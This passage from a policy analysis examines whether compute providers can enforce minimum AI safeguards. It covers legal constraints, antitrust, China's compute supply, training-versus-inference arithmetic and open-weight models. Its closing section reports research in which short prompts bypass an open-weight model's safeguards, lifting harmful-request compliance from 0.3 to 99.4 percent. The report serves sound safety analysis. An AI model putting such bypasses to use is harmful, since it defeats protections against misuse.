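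Taken literally, that announcement would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the military, so Anthropic would have lost most of its compute. The formal designation in March was much narrower, and Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude in work for the department. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court.

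The threat therefore reached Anthropic's suppliers, but there is no sign that Anthropic lost any compute because of it. Amazon and Google announced larger investments in April. In May SpaceX, one of the military's main contractors, agreed to the Colossus lease. Commercial ties make suppliers reluctant to punish a careless developer, and in this case those ties seem to have protected Anthropic from political pressure.

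On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

Unlike a filter against bioweapons, Anthropic's two restrictions limited what a government could do with the model. But they were still limits on harmful use, and officials tried to remove them by threatening the company's business relationships. If a law had already required every provider to suspend service to a developer on an official's order, Hegseth's announcement might have taken effect within hours.

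A carefully written law could reduce this danger by letting a regulator withhold compute only from developers that fall below a published minimum, and by forbidding any penalty for being stricter than the minimum. It could also require a court to review each suspension before it began, except in an emergency. The Constitution already bars officials from coercing companies into cutting ties with an organisation to punish its views, as the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). But a developer that was cut off would still need to survive without compute until a court ruled in its favour.

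### Searches and customer confidentiality

Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, reviews the terms of the three largest. Amazon does not use customers' content without their consent and discloses it only when the law requires. Microsoft's staff have no access by default, and Microsoft says it gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are somewhat looser and allow it to process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. With confidential computing, none of the three can read what a customer is processing.

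A law that made providers look inside customers' machines would conflict with the providers' contracts, and their technology sometimes prevents them from looking. The law might also violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The amendment applies only to the government, so a violation would depend partly on whether a provider is acting for itself or as the government's agent.

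Courts have considered whether a company acts as a government agent when it searches users' files mainly in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they discover them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files, because no law had compelled the scan. In another case, Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough to show that it was not a government agent.

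Lu infers that a duty to report what a provider already knows is fairly safe. A duty to search for dangerous training runs is riskier, because the large providers are not known to inspect the content of their customers' training and could hardly claim to do so for their own purposes. Automated searches add a further problem, because two federal appeals courts have held that an official who opens a flagged file without a warrant goes beyond the company's own search if no employee has looked at the file. Two other appeals courts have disagreed.

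Legal protection also depends on the type of information. A customer necessarily shares its number of chips and hours of use with the provider, and courts give less protection to information that people hand to others. The case for protecting encrypted content is stronger. Many commentators compare encryption to locking a briefcase, which shows that the owner expects privacy, and one lower court has likened encrypted files to items in an opaque container. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption cannot by itself create a constitutional right to privacy. No court had settled the question for data in the cloud when Lu wrote.

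The First Amendment's protection of free speech could limit what providers have to write or declare. In Lu's view, the government can probably require routine facts such as processing power and the length of a training run, but would have more trouble requiring a provider's opinion on whether a model is dangerous. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers came close to requiring such opinions, because providers would have had to report models based on what they might be able to do, and the proposal didn't explain who would determine that. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech, since courts have treated computer code as expression.

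Lu's argument is about monitoring, and a certificate scheme avoids most of it. The provider could count Halden's chip-hours and confirm that a regulator has approved Halden's safeguards without reading Halden's data, giving an opinion about the model or breaking encryption. Halden could also agree in its contract to let an auditor check its filters, although Lu warns that courts look at how clear and specific such consent is. The constitutional risk grows if Congress tries to close the remaining gaps by making providers search for developers that lie.

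### Agreeing on common terms

Providers could try to solve the problem of competition among themselves by agreeing not to serve any developer that lacks certain safeguards, but this would expose them to antitrust law. A company acting alone is generally free to choose its customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), but courts may treat an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customer as a boycott.

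Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In the 1930s American dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. They argued that they were preventing unfair copying, but in 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because they had set up a private system of enforcement outside the law. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. It held that companies cannot justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition is dangerous.

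An agreement among compute providers would look especially suspicious because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If they jointly refused a new developer, the developer could argue, perhaps correctly, that they were protecting those investments.

Providers could reach a similar result more safely if an independent body published a standard and each provider decided for itself whether to require it. Parler accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter to remove a competitor, but the judge found almost no evidence of any agreement between the two companies. To catch developers that split their training runs across providers, each provider could send its customer records to a regulator, which would compare them without revealing them to rival providers.

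### A legal duty for every provider

Making refusal compulsory is the best reply to the commercial objections. If every provider must refuse Halden, none of them loses it to a competitor by obeying. They don't need to agree on terms, and Halden can't accuse one of them of favouring a rival. A supplier's managers can also explain the lost revenue to shareholders more easily when the alternative is breaking the law. Nvidia seems to have wanted such instructions. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut off Megaspeed and had been told it did not.

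Even if the law required suppliers to refuse OpenAI, Oracle would still lose OpenAI's payments, and Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would still fall in value. Both companies would be tempted to overlook signs of a violation or to lobby the regulator not to find one. This supports the proposal by Sastry and colleagues to leave the decisions to regulators. At the Senate hearing, the committee's Republican chairman asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

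The duty would also do little about Google, Meta and SpaceX, which mostly supply their own computing power. Ordering these companies to refuse service would amount to regulating the developer directly, and nobody outside the company could switch off the machines.

Smaller providers could find it hard to refuse a customer, because many depend on one or two and could go bankrupt if they lost one. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Nscale relied even more heavily on ByteDance's subsidiary in 2025. The paperwork itself should not ruin smaller providers, because they can check a certificate as cheaply as Amazon can.

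Fines may not deter a company in that position. Suppose a small provider would earn $50 million in profit by serving Halden for another year, and has a one in five chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $250 million to make the expected penalty larger than the profit. If the company is worth $100 million, it can't pay that. The law would need other penalties, such as prosecuting the managers or stopping the provider from buying new chips.

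An American law would not directly bind foreign providers, but most of them need American chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 already relies on this dependence, and a similar rule could cover developers that lack safeguards. The United States could then penalize providers that disobeyed by adding them to the Entity List.

That penalty can be slow to arrive. Megaspeed was blacklisted seventeen months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision, and if the trade records are accurate, it imported hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in the meantime. A blacklisted provider also keeps the chips it already has. It can go on renting them to a developer that everyone else has refused, probably at a high price, until the chips wear out or become too slow to be worth the electricity.

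## How much frontier training runs outside US-aligned chip supply

American suppliers and their partners can enforce safeguards only on developers that need them as suppliers. The developers most likely to manage without them are in China, which has its own chip designers, foundries and cloud companies. How much compute these developers have beyond American control depends on how "beyond" is defined.

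Chinese developers use some chips from Chinese designers, which can be sold to them without an American export licence. They also use American-designed chips that Chinese companies already own, legally or not, and that nobody can take back. Finally, they rent American chips over the internet in places such as Malaysia and Japan. The United States has the least power over the Chinese chips and the most over the rented ones, because the owners of the rented chips want to keep buying from Nvidia.

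### Why chip counts mislead

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Huawei's chips are also much slower. In 8-bit arithmetic, an average 2026 Ascend is worth about 0.6 H100s, and an average Nvidia chip about 3.9. Huawei's output will equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

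H100-equivalents leave out memory speed and software, which affect training and serving differently. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) compares Nvidia's GB300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The GB300 is about five times as fast at arithmetic, about three times as fast at serving models, which depends more on memory, and eight to ten times as fast at training, which requires thousands of chips to work together without interruption. The unit therefore overstates how useful Chinese chips are for training and understates how useful they are for serving.

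### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, has the most complete public count of China's compute. It draws on company filings and press reports, and uses simulations to estimate what those leave out. It estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14 percent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

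| Source of compute | Million H100-equivalents (range) | Share of world total | What the United States can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 0.90 (0.56–1.10) | 4.5% | Restrict chipmaking machines and memory |
| American chips bought legally | 0.46 (0.40–0.57) | 2.3% | Stop further sales |
| American chips smuggled into China | 0.45 (0.19–1.35) | 2.3% | Prosecute smugglers and track new chips |
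| American chips rented abroad | 1.03 (0.60–1.80) | 5.1% | Withhold new chips from the data centre |

Other evidence roughly supports the total. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what China's models need for training and serving, and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author had not seen the first result, but says both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, ended up in China. In ChinaTalk's count, the chips physically in China make up 9 percent.

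Those chips add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a similar comparison and reports that compute shortages are holding Chinese developers back.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much of this compute is used to train frontier models. Chinese companies also use it to serve customers, recommend videos and run experiments, so the table shows how much developers could use for frontier training if they gave up other uses.

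The table also leaves out companies elsewhere that might ignore an American refusal. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, find that about a sixth of the world's AI chips belong neither to the largest companies nor to Chinese buyers. Some of the owners are smaller companies named by Epoch AI, and the rest are unknown. Most are probably ordinary businesses that would obey the rules, but a regulator would first have to identify them.

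### Chinese chips with foreign parts

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed compute. Alibaba's chip division is second, with an estimated 470,000 chips sold. Each is equivalent to 0.15 H100s, so Alibaba's chips add 70,500 H100-equivalents. Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller designers make up the rest.

Many of these chips depended on foreign factories. The Decoder reports that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) despite export controls. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Some of the compute in the table's first row therefore came from US-aligned factories that are no longer supposed to supply Huawei.

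### American chips inside China

Before each round of export controls took effect, Chinese companies bought the best chips they legally could. Their largest purchase by number was about 1.5 million H20s, slow chips that Nvidia designed for China, which came to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving models.

The H200, which the US government began to license in 2026, is much more useful for training. It performs as many operations a second as an H100 and has more memory. The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government has let in few of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

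Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion, far more than the quarter's sales. Both figures can be right only if Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or has not yet recorded them.

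If there are that many chips in Hong Kong, they are equivalent to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026, and Beijing could add them to China's supply within weeks. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. So far China has imported far fewer because it wants to be independent of American technology.

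Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to 530,000 on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gives 700,000.

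About 90 percent of the count of missing chips comes from two cases, the Supermicro prosecution and the blacklisted Singapore company Megaspeed, and the allegations in them are largely unproven. The detection rate is also partly a guess, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 is also sensitive to new cases, and rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro charges became public.

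Trade statistics suggest that the true figure is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Purchases that researchers can trace to a named buyer are tiny in comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about half a year.

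### Renting abroad

Overseas rental is probably the largest source of compute for Chinese developers, and the one whose size is least certain. ChinaTalk estimates it at about one million H100-equivalents, based on known projects, mainly a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure covers rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper figure is a ceiling that includes all American compute available to rent commercially worldwide, and King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower figure.

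Tencent's December 2025 deal with a Japanese provider is typical in size for these contracts. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than two months at 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. Many such contracts last five to seven years.

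The signal delay between China and the data centre seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using this compute for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it would. During training the chips exchange data mainly with one another, so their distance from the developer hardly matters. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia, and OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to rented servers in Malaysia.

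Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, providers need a licence to continue large rentals of this kind. If the United States enforces the rule strictly, Chinese developers could lose about a third of their compute. The United States can therefore still restrict this part of their supply, even though it is outside US territory.

### Yield and memory

SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the silicon several times with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. According to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware, SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a silicon wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three at TSMC for a similar process.

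Many of the dies also have defects. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is e^(−AD), where A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one defect for every five square centimetres. A die of 6.65 square centimetres, the size in the Ascend 910C, then has a 26 percent chance of being free of defects. For a die of 4 square centimetres, the size in the newer 950, the chance is 45 percent. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason and accepted a slower chip.

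Even so, SMIC's capacity is no longer the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. Ascend has to share this capacity with other products, including Huawei's phone chips and the AI chips of Cambricon, which aimed to make 500,000 of them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

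High-bandwidth memory is the bigger problem for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows the effect of this limited supply.

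| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only one chip in six has Chinese HBM. The 950PR avoids the shortage, but its memory is slow, so it suits only part of the work of answering requests.

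Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would make about one two-hundredth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, which multiply to roughly 200. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory should fall to 11 times as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte should rise to nine times, so Huawei would still make only about a hundredth as much compute.

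### What the leading Chinese models ran on

Developers often announce that a model "runs on" Chinese chips, which may mean only that the chips serve the trained model to users. The table therefore separates serving from pre-training, the stage of training that needs the most compute.

| Model | Chips for pre-training | Chinese chips for serving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Nvidia H800s | Yes, Ascend 910Cs |
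| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | Nvidia H800s | Not known |
| Alibaba's and ByteDance's leading models (2025) | Largely Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia | Not known |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, 2025) | About 6,000 Ascends | Probably Ascends |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | Not disclosed | Yes, Ascends |
| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | More than 50,000 Chinese chips | Not known |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | Not disclosed, probably Nvidia | Not known |

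Until recently, training on Chinese chips was rare. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found only two models trained on them among the Chinese models it counted. DeepSeek V3, the basis of the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to congressional testimony by Gregory Allen. When DeepSeek tried to train a successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

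Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of V4's training on Huawei's Ascend chips, without saying which stage. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most users chose the smaller version of V4, compared with current demand of perhaps 3 to 10 trillion. An American ban on supplying DeepSeek might therefore delay its next model but would probably not stop it from serving V4.

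LongCat 2.0 is the clearest example of a large model trained on Chinese chips. It has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, which saves a lot of compute. Meituan, a food delivery company, trained it on 35 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six operations per weight per token, the total was

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cunningham estimates that this took about a month. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer designs and suggests the Ascend 910B or something similar. Some of those chips may contain dies from TSMC, so even LongCat may not have been independent of US-aligned factories. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

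Kimi K3 is closer to the frontier, and Western commentators have called it frontier-class. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that Moonshot used as much data as Meituan. That is about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in many American proposals, so a rule with that threshold would not have covered K3 even if Moonshot had rented all its chips from Amazon.

A training run the size of K3's would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 days depending on how often the machines fail. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make more than 300,000 950DTs in 2026. The final run may use only a fifth of the compute needed to develop a new model, since developers first have to test designs and train smaller versions. Even so, a Chinese company with priority access to Huawei's chips could probably train a model like K3 without Nvidia chips.

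Larger runs are possible too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips. The site is far smaller than the largest American ones, with about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, but it is already big enough to train a model above the threshold. If Huawei gave the whole site to one training run in 16-bit arithmetic and reached 30 percent of top speed, the run would reach 10^26 operations in 48 days, though failures and restarts might stretch that to between two and four months.

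### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios below estimate how much new compute China could obtain in 2030 without US permission. They leave out licensed sales and overseas rentals, which the US government can stop. The low scenario starts from Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese memory, and assumes growth of 50 percent a year through 2030.

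The other two scenarios start from Epoch AI's calculation that an 18-fold increase in China's HBM capacity between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The high scenario uses the top of that range. The middle scenario assumes a tenfold increase, which Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT, and reduces the range's midpoint proportionally, to 8.3 million. Each scenario assumes that Huawei gets 65 percent of China's HBM and that other Chinese designers use the rest equally well.

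The middle scenario assumes 280,000 smuggled chips, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, and the high scenario assumes 751,000, the upper limit of that estimate. Each smuggled chip in 2030 counts as ten H100s because Nvidia's chips keep getting faster.

| New compute in 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China (million H100-equivalents) | 3.5 | 13 | 28 |
| Smuggled (million H100-equivalents) | None | 2.8 | 7.5 |
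| Total (million H100-equivalents) | 3.5 | 16 | 35 |
| Compared with Nvidia's output, if that stops growing in 2028 | 3.5% | 16% | 35% |
| Compared with Nvidia's output, if that doubles each year after 2028 | 0.9% | 4% | 9% |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. The last row is more realistic than the row above it, since Epoch AI finds that the total compute of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. The middle scenario is not a prediction, because China might solve its memory problem sooner, or the United States and its allies might stop servicing the foreign machines that Chinese chipmakers still rely on.

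China does not approach Nvidia's output in any of these scenarios, but it needs much less than that to train a frontier model. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, from 10^26 operations in late 2026 to about 2.6 × 10^28 in late 2030. A developer that used 30 percent of its chips' top speed in 8-bit arithmetic would need 5.5 million H100-equivalents to finish such a run in 90 days. In the middle scenario, China adds almost three times that many in 2030. In the low scenario, the run would take nearly five months on all the chips China adds that year.

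These figures depend on the size of today's largest training runs, which companies rarely publish. If those runs already use five times as much compute as assumed here, a run of that size would take about five months on all of the middle scenario's new chips and two years on all of the low scenario's. American controls could then keep China from training frontier models for a while.

They could not keep it from reaching the abilities of 2026. Even if algorithms did not improve, 22,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, and Horinger has almost four times that many today.

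### One developer may be enough

China's share of world compute is a poor guide to how well minimum safeguards would work, because people who want to misuse AI can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The share is a better measure of how many models Chinese developers can train, how many users they can serve and how quickly they can test new ideas. Even if American suppliers made OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX adopt good filters, one Chinese developer with 2 percent of the world's compute could undo much of the benefit by not using them.

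A shortage of compute limits the damage in some ways. A developer with few chips may be unable to serve many foreign users, although this matters less if it publishes the weights and those users run the model themselves. The developer may also reach each dangerous ability months or years after the leading American companies, which leaves time to build defences.

American control of chips can delay dangerous models trained outside the US-aligned chip supply and reduce the number of developers able to build them. Lasting minimum safeguards would need the cooperation of the governments that control the remaining compute, most of which is in China.

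### Could China enforce the same minimum?

Chinese rules, unlike American federal law, already require models to be checked before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Several hundred services had registered by the end of 2025.

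A 2024 Chinese technical standard calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and a refusal rate of at least 95 percent on a sample of them. Another bank contains questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. The standard sets a measurable minimum safeguard, and regulators can keep a model that fails it off the Chinese market.

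However, the standard's list of 31 risks mainly covers political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights, rather than weapons and cyberattacks. A model that refuses every question about Chinese politics could still explain how to attack a power station. The measures also exempt research, internal use and services that are not available to the public in China, so a developer could train a model and offer it only abroad without registering it.

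The company that offers the service must register, not the one that rents out the chips. Beijing could make registration a condition of access to compute by ordering Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and other cloud companies to supply frontier-scale capacity only to developers that had passed the tests. These companies develop their own models, so they would have the same conflict of interest as Google or SpaceX.

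The Chinese government could probably make Chinese developers follow minimum safeguards more easily than the American government could. It has kept hundreds of thousands of H200s away from its largest technology companies even though they are short of compute. It has less control over smuggled American chips. Selling them is not illegal in China, and reporters have found 70 to 100 dealers, so officials may not know where all of those chips are. But the dealers mostly supply small clusters, and the state would find it hard to overlook a frontier developer.

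Export controls that Beijing proposed on October 16, 2026 could give it another point of control. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, and AsiaOne reported that preventing misuse was one of the stated aims. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, and officials could make safeguards a condition of that permission. But the draft exempts or eases the main ways people outside China use Chinese models. It does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

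Talks between the United States and China have produced little detail so far. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Voice of America, but the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Neither government has announced a commitment on compute or on safeguards against misuse.

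A narrow agreement is still conceivable, because an engineered pathogen or an attack on the banking system could harm both countries. Each government could make its own cloud companies require the same few safeguards. At first, neither would have to let the other's officials inspect its data centres. Outsiders could test refusals and filters on any public service, but they couldn't check how secure the weights are or whether selected customers get exceptions.

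Chinese developers rent about a third of their compute abroad, and their providers now need American licences to continue. Washington could grant those licences more readily to providers whose Chinese customers have had their safeguards independently certified. That would give the developers a reason to accept minimum safeguards before Huawei can replace the rented chips. But officials who see the rentals mainly as a threat to America's lead would object to any licence that let Chinese developers train better models, however good their safeguards were.

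## What can be enforced after the weights exist

Conditions on compute, whether the US or China sets them, work best while a developer still needs thousands of chips to train its model. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on a tiny fraction of those chips, so a supplier that could have stopped the training may then be unable to control how people use the model.

### The arithmetic of training and use

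For each token that a model processes, the chips multiply each weight by a number and add the result to a total, which makes two operations per weight. In training they also work out how to change each weight, which takes about four more. For a model with N weights, this gives two approximations:

training ≈ 6 × N × training tokens

inference ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and N is the number of these active weights. The formulas leave out some smaller computations, such as relating each token to earlier ones in a long text.

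DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Generating a billion tokens, the length of several thousand novels, takes

2 × 37 billion × 1 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about 44,000 times less. A server with eight H100s could do it in roughly 13 hours at 20 percent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. (Chips usually run further below their top speed in inference than in training, because they often wait for weights to arrive from memory.)

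Memory is a tighter limit than speed. The server has to hold all of the model's 671 billion weights, since the next token could need any of them. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s. The owner would have to add a second server or store each weight in fewer bits, which usually reduces accuracy a little.

The leading open-weight model of December 2026 is much larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot built it by further training its earlier model K3. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens or chips it used for K3, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained a previous model on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 used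 the same number, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Cunningham's estimate, which assumes more data, is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither figure includes the later training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

Generating a billion tokens with K3.1 Pro takes about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 46,000 times less than the lower estimate and 115,000 times less than the higher one. The weights take up 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit form and 1.4 terabytes in 4-bit form. The 4-bit version fits on three servers with 24 H100s in total, which could generate the billion tokens in about 12 hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $600. 问舟 notes that consumer graphics cards can hardly run a model of this size, but a small company could rent enough chips for a day without attracting attention.

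Training even a less capable model than K3.1 Pro takes a far more visible cluster than running K3.1 Pro does. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 33 billion active weights and a training budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200s. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 18 million, one and a half times the threshold in the American remote-access rule. The 24 H100s that can run K3.1 Pro reach 3 percent of that threshold.

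### Published weights

A developer gives up control of its weights when it publishes them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far published models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of abilities and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of about four months. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

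Gaps in some abilities are larger than a single index shows. In tests by Amazon (2026), K3.1 Pro scored 73.3 on a benchmark of office automation, close to the 76.4 of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. But on Amazon's set of very long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 and Ergo 20.5, against 72.6 for Fable 5.2. Both open-weight models beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 7.3 and 5.7. The open-weight models are therefore far behind on these tasks, but they may catch up soon.

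There is a similar gap in hacking ability. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes for testing AI examined the original K3, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results. One test gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack from it. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

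Once a model's weights are public, a compute provider cannot control the copies on other people's machines. Securing the weights doesn't help either, because the developer releases them deliberately. As a condition of the original training, a supplier could have required the developer to promise not to publish the weights, or a regulator could have required safeguards that remain in the weights after publication.

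### How durable safeguards are

Current safeguards work poorly once a model's weights are published. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4 percent once they had bypassed its safeguards. Moonshot, the model's developer, can add a filter to its own service, but not to copies that people have already downloaded.

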